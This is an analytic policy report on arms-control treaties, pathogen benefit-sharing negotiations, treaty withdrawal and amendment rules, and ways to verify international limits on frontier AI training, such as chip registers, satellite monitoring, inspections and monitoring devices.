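The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and treats them all alike, since none may keep chemical weapons. Members restrict trade in the most sensitive chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared weapons sites and to some ordinary chemical plants. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and inspectors can arrive with 12 hours' notice.

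The voting rule for challenge inspections favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW Executive Council's 41 members, or 31, vote to stop it, so it proceeds if 11 members decline to do so. If the Council had to approve each inspection by its usual two-thirds majority, the accuser would need 28 votes. Yet no member state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

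Members have had more success with the weapons they declared. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors watched them destroy it all. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline, and Russia was late too. The work was expensive, and people living near the American sites worried about burning the chemicals, but neither country was trying to keep its weapons. Other countries helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. These delays are the kind of breach Chayes and Chayes would expect.

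Syria deliberately breached the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and in 2017 used it to end the mandate of the team that was identifying those responsible.

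The OPCW's members could act without Russia's consent because they can decide by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 they gave the organisation the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Neither step made the Syrian government confess or disarm. After rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in to search for remaining chemical weapons. Majority voting helped to establish the facts, but a military threat in 2013 and the change of government in 2024 did more to give inspectors access to the weapons.

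### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but many do not. A support unit of three or four people handles the administrative work.

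Governments accepted a ban without checks partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that the weapons were of limited military use. The Soviet Union concluded otherwise, and from 1973 it built up a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It did this while it was one of three governments responsible for administering the treaty. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when two of its senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

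Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the 1990s working out how to verify the ban, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it. Its ambassador argued that a country could still hide weapons work at sites it did not have to declare. American officials also worried that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. Addressing the first objection would worsen the second, because a wider search for hidden weapons work would take inspectors into more laboratories doing legitimate work.

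Biology is difficult to police because a vaccine maker and a weapons maker can use much the same equipment, and a small stock of microbes can grow into a large one. As a made-up example, suppose a country has 2,000 biology laboratories, one of which secretly works on weapons, and each honest laboratory has a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious. Inspectors would have about 100 false alarms to investigate for one real violation. If a country had only 20 plants able to enrich uranium, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, most rounds of inspection would produce no false alarms.

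The American objection was partly sound, but the draft would still have let inspectors demand answers that nobody can demand now. It might also have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to discuss verification again, along with scientific advice and technical help. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on the less controversial items. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI might help pick out the few suspicious laboratories among thousands, but governments would still have to let inspectors in. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

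### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

In the weapons treaties, the strongest states usually have what the others want. Pandemics can reverse this, because a new disease may appear first in a poor country, and laboratories in rich countries need samples or genetic sequences of the pathogen to develop tests and vaccines.

Indonesia used this advantage in 2007, when it stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu. A foreign company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had no assurance that its people would have access to it. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that companies wanting such samples should sign contracts in advance, promising a share of their vaccines or other help in a flu pandemic. There has been no flu pandemic since, so nobody knows whether the companies will keep their promises.

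During COVID-19, poorer countries again waited for vaccines while richer ones bought most of the early supply. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a wider bargain, the *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic. At least half of that would be donated and the rest offered at affordable prices, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. A fixed share was one of developing countries' main demands, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports.

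Members left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which they have not finished. States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

The main dispute is over contracts. Suppose that reporting an outbreak and sharing samples costs a poor country 1 in lost trade and tourism and is worth 10 to rich countries, which promise vaccines worth 3 in return. If they keep the promise, the poor country gains 2 and the rich countries gain 7. But once the rich countries have the genetic sequence, they can save 3 by breaking the promise, and the poor country cannot take the sequence back. If p is the probability that the rich countries keep the promise, the poor country's expected gain is 3p − 1, so it should share only if p is above one third. A contract signed beforehand can raise p.

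In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would bind users of pathogen samples and data to enforceable duties from the moment they get access (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The European Union and other rich countries replied that imposing every duty at the start of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. A duty that begins only when a company has a product to sell may come too late to enforce, but the samples are of little use if researchers avoid the system.

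The two sides proposed rival designs in July 2026. Both would create a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and give each sample a permanent identifier so that others could trace its use.

| | Africa Group's proposal | European Union's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and raw data | Institutions in the countries that supply them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
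| When users take on duties | Early, in return for access | More flexibly, depending on the type of access |
| Main advantage | Suppliers keep control | More laboratories and companies may take part |

In May 2026 members gave themselves another year and told the negotiators to develop legally binding contracts between users and the WHO, which makes a purely voluntary system less likely. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke when talks resumed in September called for such contracts. Days earlier, the European Union's negotiator had warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for developing countries, describes the September round as calm, with views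 moving closer but no consensus. Negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover. After another round in November, members repeated that they aimed to finish by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

Poorer countries' advantage is short-lived, because once a disease has spread, laboratories elsewhere can collect their own samples. A country that withholds samples also delays the vaccine its own people need, so its threat to withhold them is not entirely believable. These countries are therefore in a stronger position negotiating before an outbreak than they will be during one. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, so even a good annex might not bind some of the most important companies.

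### What made checking possible

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, which have inspectors, with the biological weapons agreement, which has none. But inspectors were seldom the first to expose a serious violation.

| Case | How the violation came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Special inspections after a lost war | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
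| North Korea, nuclear | Samples taken by ordinary inspectors | It left the treaty and built weapons |
| Iran, nuclear | An exile group | Sanctions, then a deal that collapsed |
| Soviet Union, biological | Defectors | The programme shrank as the Soviet state broke up |
| Syria, chemical | Attacks with many victims | It gave up most of its stock but kept using chemical weapons |

Inspectors were more useful for confirming suspicions than for raising them, because other governments could trust their findings more than a rival's accusation. A good agreement should therefore let inspectors follow up outside tips and should protect the people who provide them. Inspectors may also have deterred some violations, which would not appear in any list of known cases.

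Verification worked best where the weapon needed a scarce material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are not readily available in nature, and making either takes large, specialised plants that leave traces. If inspectors can account for that material, they don't have to monitor every physicist. Biological weapons have no similar bottleneck, but people who hope to verify limits on AI look for one in advanced computer chips.

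The number of sites also affects how thorough inspections can be. American and Russian inspectors could cover each other's missile bases in a few visits a year because there were only dozens of bases, all visible to satellites. The OPCW can inspect only a small share of the thousands of chemical plants each year, so it concentrates on those that handle the most dangerous substances.

Powerful states also have to want the same result. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, so they wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In the 1970s they joined other suppliers in restricting exports of nuclear equipment. It is easier for rivals to accept an agreement that denies a technology to other countries than one that limits their own use of it, though the countries denied it may resent the agreement.

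That common interest can fade. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, makes every decision by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has obstructed updates to the list of controlled goods, so other members have had to agree on new controls among themselves. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member.

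## How should an agreement change, or end, as knowledge changes?

An agreement on a long-term risk will need changes at some point because it has to last for decades while science and technology move on. If later governments can easily change or leave it, they may abandon it once it becomes a burden. But making this too hard may leave them stuck with limits that no longer make sense, which goes against Weiss's principle of keeping later generations' options open. Russia, for example, can hold up changes to the Wassenaar list because every member has to agree to them.

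Governments sometimes join treaties partly to bind their successors. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models governments that want strict environmental policy in future but put it off while they are in office. Without this bias, a demanding treaty could keep at most three members. If each government instead gives later years only 60 percent of the weight it gives the present, and a country's pollution harms itself ten times as much as any other country, the paper's formula implies that the treaty could keep ten members. But if pollution harms every country equally, as carbon dioxide does in the model, the limit stays at three however short-sighted governments are. The wish to bind successors therefore helps sustain larger treaties most when a danger falls heavily on the country that causes it.

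### Ways to keep a treaty up to date

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes provisions for changing, suspending or leaving a treaty as insurance policies. Each has a cost.

| Tool | How it works | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | States agree on aims first and detailed duties later | The ozone agreements | Protocols may take years, and members can refuse to join them |
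| Amendment by consent | A change applies only to members that accept it | The Kigali Amendment | Members end up with different duties |
| Amendment by majority | A large majority can bind every member | Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol | States may not join a treaty that others can rewrite |
| Technical annex | Members update a list without reopening the treaty | In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its list | It suits details, not the main bargain |
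| Review conference | Members meet at fixed intervals to assess the treaty | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, every five years | Under a consensus rule, one member can block the outcome |
| Sunset and renewal | The treaty expires unless members extend it | New START | It may expire when relations are at their worst |
| Reservation | A state joins but opts out of a particular clause | Common in human rights treaties | Other members get less than they bargained for |
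| Emergency suspension | A member sets a duty aside for a time | Under GATT, members could restrict imports that seriously harmed an industry | Members may stop complying when it matters most |
| Withdrawal with notice | A member leaves after a set period | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | A state can leave in order to do what the treaty forbids |

Clauses that let governments suspend treaty obligations in an emergency have a mixed record. GATT members used theirs 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Helfer also cites two studies of human rights treaties that let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Stable democracies with strong courts usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Autocracies violated more rights during emergencies, including some that the treaties never allow governments to suspend. Such a clause would be even riskier in a treaty to prevent catastrophe,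 because one lapse might do permanent harm.

### What the law of treaties allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies rules for ending or leaving a treaty that has none of its own. Three of the Convention's articles matter most here.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can end or leave a treaty as its text allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars states from leaving unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 62, a state may leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms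 what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty.

North Korea tested these rules in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the omission was deliberate, since similar treaties of the time had exit clauses (Helfer, 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). The UN Secretary-General said that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and Denmark refused. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee.

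Whether states could leave an AI treaty with no exit clause is less clear. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who drafted the Vienna Convention, proposed that disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely but that states should be free to leave those on scientific and technical cooperation. Other drafters could not agree on his lists, so the final text refers to a treaty's "nature" without listing types. An agreement that limited AI and also shared its benefits could fall into either group.

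Article 62 would be a poor substitute for an exit clause. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars disagree about whether it works in practice. A state would also struggle to invoke Article 62 after a sudden advance by a country outside an AI treaty, because negotiators already expect rapid advances and the state would have to show that the parties had not foreseen this one.

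Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach radically changes every other party's position, any of them can suspend its own duties. A state that caught a rival secretly training a forbidden AI model could probably do this without leaving the treaty.

### Why a way out can lead states to promise more

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had a withdrawal clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were six and twelve months.

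They also found that states tailored withdrawal clauses to the problem at hand. Notice periods, which run from the day a state announces its exit, tended to be longer where members could gain by cheating. Waiting periods, during which no state may leave, tended to be longer where a later government might want to break the promise. Like Koremenos's larger sample, these findings show what negotiators chose but not whether the clauses worked.

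A right to withdraw can encourage states to join an agreement. Suppose a state is considering a ten-year agreement that has a 60 percent chance of turning out well for it, and it will know after one year whether the agreement is a good one. If it can then leave by giving a year's notice, it would be bound by a bad agreement for two years instead of ten.

| Version of the agreement | Yearly result if it turns out well | Yearly result if it turns out badly | Expected total with no exit | Expected total with exit |
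|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +2 | −4 | −4 | +8.8 |
| Strict | +3 | −10 | −22 | +10 |

Without an exit, the state rejects both versions. With one, it would accept either and prefers the strict one.

However, everyone else can also leave, and members who expect others to leave have less reason to invest in complying. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) therefore argues that a long notice period can attract members, because it protects them against a partner's sudden exit. Helfer counted 1,546 exits between 1945 and 2004, from just 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements he studied. He concludes that exits are infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice, although lawyers have often assumed they are extremely rare.

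A waiting period for withdrawal can outlast one government, but it protects a treaty only in its early years. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the country was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). By his second term the three-year bar had expired, so one year's notice was enough.

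### When to relax limits on AI

These tools mostly govern how one state leaves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks instead how members should decide that a danger has passed. The paper surveys eight sets of agreements, none of which specifies the conditions under which it has served its purpose and should end.

| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | Who has left |
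|---|---|---|---|
| START | 15 years, renewable | Six months | No one |
| Washington Naval Treaty | A minimum term, then until a member gave notice | Two years | Japan, whose notice ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, though others dispute its exit |
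| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Twelve months | No one |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | No one |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | Twelve months, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | No end date | Twelve months, after the first four years | No one |

Most of these agreements don't need conditions for loosening their limits, because few people expect biological weapons to become safe or want CFCs back. But AI could bring large benefits if developers learned to control it, and limits that never loosened could deprive people of those benefits.

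Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train any one AI model, much as in a 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence. Some countries outside the agreement are well behind but could catch up, and no member can shut down another's chips. A relaxation condition is a condition agreed in advance under which members would raise the cap. Finke judges the candidates by four criteria:

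- Accuracy: does meeting the condition show that the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it?
- Verifiability: can all members tell whether the condition has been met?
- Sovereignty: can a state still change course if its own view of the danger changes?
- Precedent: have states used such a condition successfully before?

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

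| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the cap stays unless all agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
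| Safety research and preparation advance enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members leave the condition to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Each candidate condition for lifting the cap has weaknesses. A fixed period is easy to check, but companies could spend it preparing to race once it ends. An absence of incidents is little evidence that more powerful systems would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. If the condition were a joint project that had to include a particular state, that state could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

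Progress in preparedness is closest to what members would want to know, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could judge whether there had been enough, though governments might not accept its judgement. Members could instead require a technical result, such as a mathematical proof that a system won't do certain things, or a system that withstands determined attempts to misuse it. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. None got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. Members might therefore want a way to lower the cap again if it turned out that a condition had been met without the progress it was meant to show.

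Because nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends that members accept the cap now and create an organisation to propose conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events.

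This gives an advantage to anyone who wants the cap to end. If extending the cap takes everyone's consent, one member could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for it to expire. Finke suggests that members could let an agreed subset decide, which would reduce the problem.

### Is four months' notice right?

Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. Suppose a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. With a four-month notice period, members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. That period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements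 that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

A much longer wait could be dangerous because leads in AI are short. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A lead of that size could disappear during the twelve-month notice period in Article 56 if an outsider kept advancing while members stayed under the cap.

But the calculation depends on members spotting the construction at once. If they noticed it two months late, the outsider would have a two-month head start. As algorithms improve, an outsider might also reach the same ability in a data centre it already had, with no construction to spot. Finke accepts that building times could fall, which would make even four months too long.

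The calculation also leaves out the effect on members that stay. A cap on training doesn't stop a member from building data centres, so it could finish one, give notice and start a training run above the cap four months later. A rival that started building its own when notice was given, and needed twelve months, would be eight months behind, slightly more than China's average lag. Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods are longer in agreements where members gain by cheating, which suggests that this agreement needs more notice than most.

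An agreement might work better with separate procedures for raising the cap and for withdrawing. An outsider's advance threatens all the members, so a large majority could raise the cap for everyone at short notice, and no single member could block it. A member that wanted to leave on its own would have to give much longer notice. A government that didn't trust the others to act in time would be less willing to accept this arrangement.

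The five-year period looks more doubtful than the four-month one. Finke notes that progress would continue under the cap through better algorithms and data. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after five years a fixed cap would allow abilities that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start. The new organisation would therefore need the power to propose lowering the cap as well as raising it, and to do so well before the five years were up.

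### A framework convention for AI?

Governments may not be ready to accept any cap. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention may be the most practical way to start. They fear that the United States and its allies will otherwise make one treaty on the safety of AI models, while China and developing countries make another on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could include broad promises on both and leave the details to protocols, which governments could write once they have better evidence. A detailed treaty written in haste could leave bad rules in place for decades, since treaties with many members are hard to amend.

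The main objection, which Villalobos and Maas take seriously, is the time it takes to agree on protocols.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | Four months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol on biosafety | 10 years |
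| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources | 21 years |

Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who points out that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be slow as well. Even the ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from signing their convention to signing its first protocol. Some states may also join a convention for its vague promises and then refuse the protocols.

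They therefore propose a hybrid. From the start, members would accept specific duties where they already agree, for example on red lines, and an institution would check compliance. The convention would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or AI's benefits depend on following the rules.

The hybrid is better than a bare framework, but deadlines are its weakest part because a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige governments to agree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to pursue talks on nuclear disarmament for more than half a century, and members of the World Health Organization gave themselves another year when they hadn't finished the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. The specific duties may also be the ones that burden governments least, since those are the easiest to agree on.

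Under Finke's plan, members accept the limits first and work out later when to loosen them, which reverses the usual order. That suits a fast-moving danger much better, but it requires the leading states to make the hardest decision at the start. If they won't, a framework convention could still be useful for research and benefit-sharing, where a delay of several years would do less harm. It would be a mistake to delay limits on the most dangerous systems until the convention's protocols are agreed.

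## Could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

The United States and China would probably limit their most dangerous AI systems only if each could check that the other was doing the same. Inspectors would have to find out different things depending on what the two governments promise.

| Promise | What inspectors need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than a set amount of computing | Where the advanced chips are and what they have been doing | Some chips may be hidden |
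| Keep advanced chips at declared sites | Who made, sold and installed each chip | Companies sold millions of chips before anyone tracked them |
| Release only models that passed agreed tests | Whether the released model is the one the testers saw | Tests can miss dangers |
| Avoid certain kinds of research | What researchers are working on | Many experiments need only a few chips |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four checks that a limit on AI training would require. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared training runs truthfully, that those runs follow the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a large data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if hidden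 ones were easy to build.

### Why most proposals start with chips

AI developers need chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and need powerful cooling. Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium.

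Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but the data centres it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

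### Turning a limit into chips and days

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers often use as a unit of comparison, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers get 40 percent of that in practice, one chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Reaching the limit would take about 29,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips running for 29 days or 100 chips for 290. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

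Other proposals set very different limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) starts from 10²⁵ operations, and two other plans ban only runs above 10²⁷.

| Limit in operations | Who proposes it | H100s that reach it in 29 days | Power they draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, as the point where monitoring begins | 10 | 0.01 megawatts |
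| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, as a ban | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues, as a ban | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | Two other plans, as a ban | 1 million | 1,000 megawatts |

A violator who is willing to wait can do the same computation with fewer chips, so Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²².

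Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the limit, could then be reached within the limit in just over two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 289 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |
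| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 11 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4 days |

Faster chips would shorten these times. To block the same abilities, governments would have to lower the limit at the same rate, from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Ten H100s, slightly more than one server usually holds, could do that many operations in 12 days.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to revise limits every year or even every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit when a model matches an older one's results on a broad set of tests with less computing. The panel could account for progress that developers publish or declare, but not for a better algorithm that someone kept secret.

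### What each method can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those a state can use alone, those that need the other side to grant access, and those that need special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long many of them would take to get ready if governments strongly supported the work. The last column below draws mainly on those estimates.

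| Method | What it can detect | What secrets it exposes | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nothing alone, but other evidence can contradict them | Sites, and sometimes training plans | Yes |
| Chip register | Missing chips | Who owns chips and where they are | Within a year |
| Satellite and energy data | Large undeclared data centres | Few | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | The site's layout, and code if inspectors read it | Within a year |
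| Devices that record or limit chip use | Forbidden training runs | Few, unless their security fails | Mostly one to five years away |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever people reveal | Yes, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Tests by a shared body | Dangerous abilities in declared models | The model, if security fails | Partly |

The European Union's AI law, the reporting rules the United States had until January 2025 and Britain's voluntary system all rely on figures that developers report themselves about their AI computing. None of the three has an independent technical way to check these figures, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Such declarations would still be useful in a treaty, because they give inspectors a specific claim to test.

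A register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites to see if the listed chips were there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a way to check location from a distance, which it classes as novel but not invasive. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. The check depends on a key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who copied the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought this method needed two to four more years.

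Satellites can monitor a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these sites have an unusual amount of cooling equipment for the size of their buildings. In one open test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. It can also be hard to identify data centres from electricity records, because paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night too.

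### Inspectors and monitoring devices

With existing technology, inspectors can count chips, check their identification numbers and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. But counting chips doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one, and reading the code would expose some of a company's or government's most valuable secrets.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips, which would let inspectors prevent large training runs without reading code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A single group can run a model for users, but a large training run usually needs many groups to constantly exchange large amounts of data, which the slow connections would prevent. Scher and Thiergart thought governments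 could do this within a year using existing equipment, but the method would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication.

Monitoring devices could reveal more without showing inspectors the code. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds:

- security features inside the AI chip that keep a signed record of what it did
- separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips
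- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use

Inspectors could then pick random parts of a declared training run, repeat them in a small data centre that both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same result. They would also add up all the declared work to see whether it accounted for the chips' time.

This accounting gets harder as data centres grow. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. The remaining 15,000 chip-days are about half of what a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5 percent gap would be enough for five such runs.

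The devices also have to withstand a government's attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips could do this, since researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in other products. Governments may also distrust chips that a rival designed or made. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to secure and could attach to existing chips, but this would require making and installing a great many of them.

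Some chips could limit their own use. For example, a chip might stop working unless an international body regularly renewed its licence. Nvidia tried something similar with graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but miners found ways around the limit.

Research has continued, but these devices are still far from ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, as raw evidence of how the chips were used. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so they might be in general use in five and a half to eight years.

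Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments that can't wait for better technology could give inspectors much more access instead. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. That would be convincing, but it would also shut down AI services that people and businesses rely on.

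### What people and tests can reveal

Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. An agreement could require developers to let inspectors meet staff regularly and in private, so that a worried employee would not have to seek them out. It could also reward whistleblowers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families might help.

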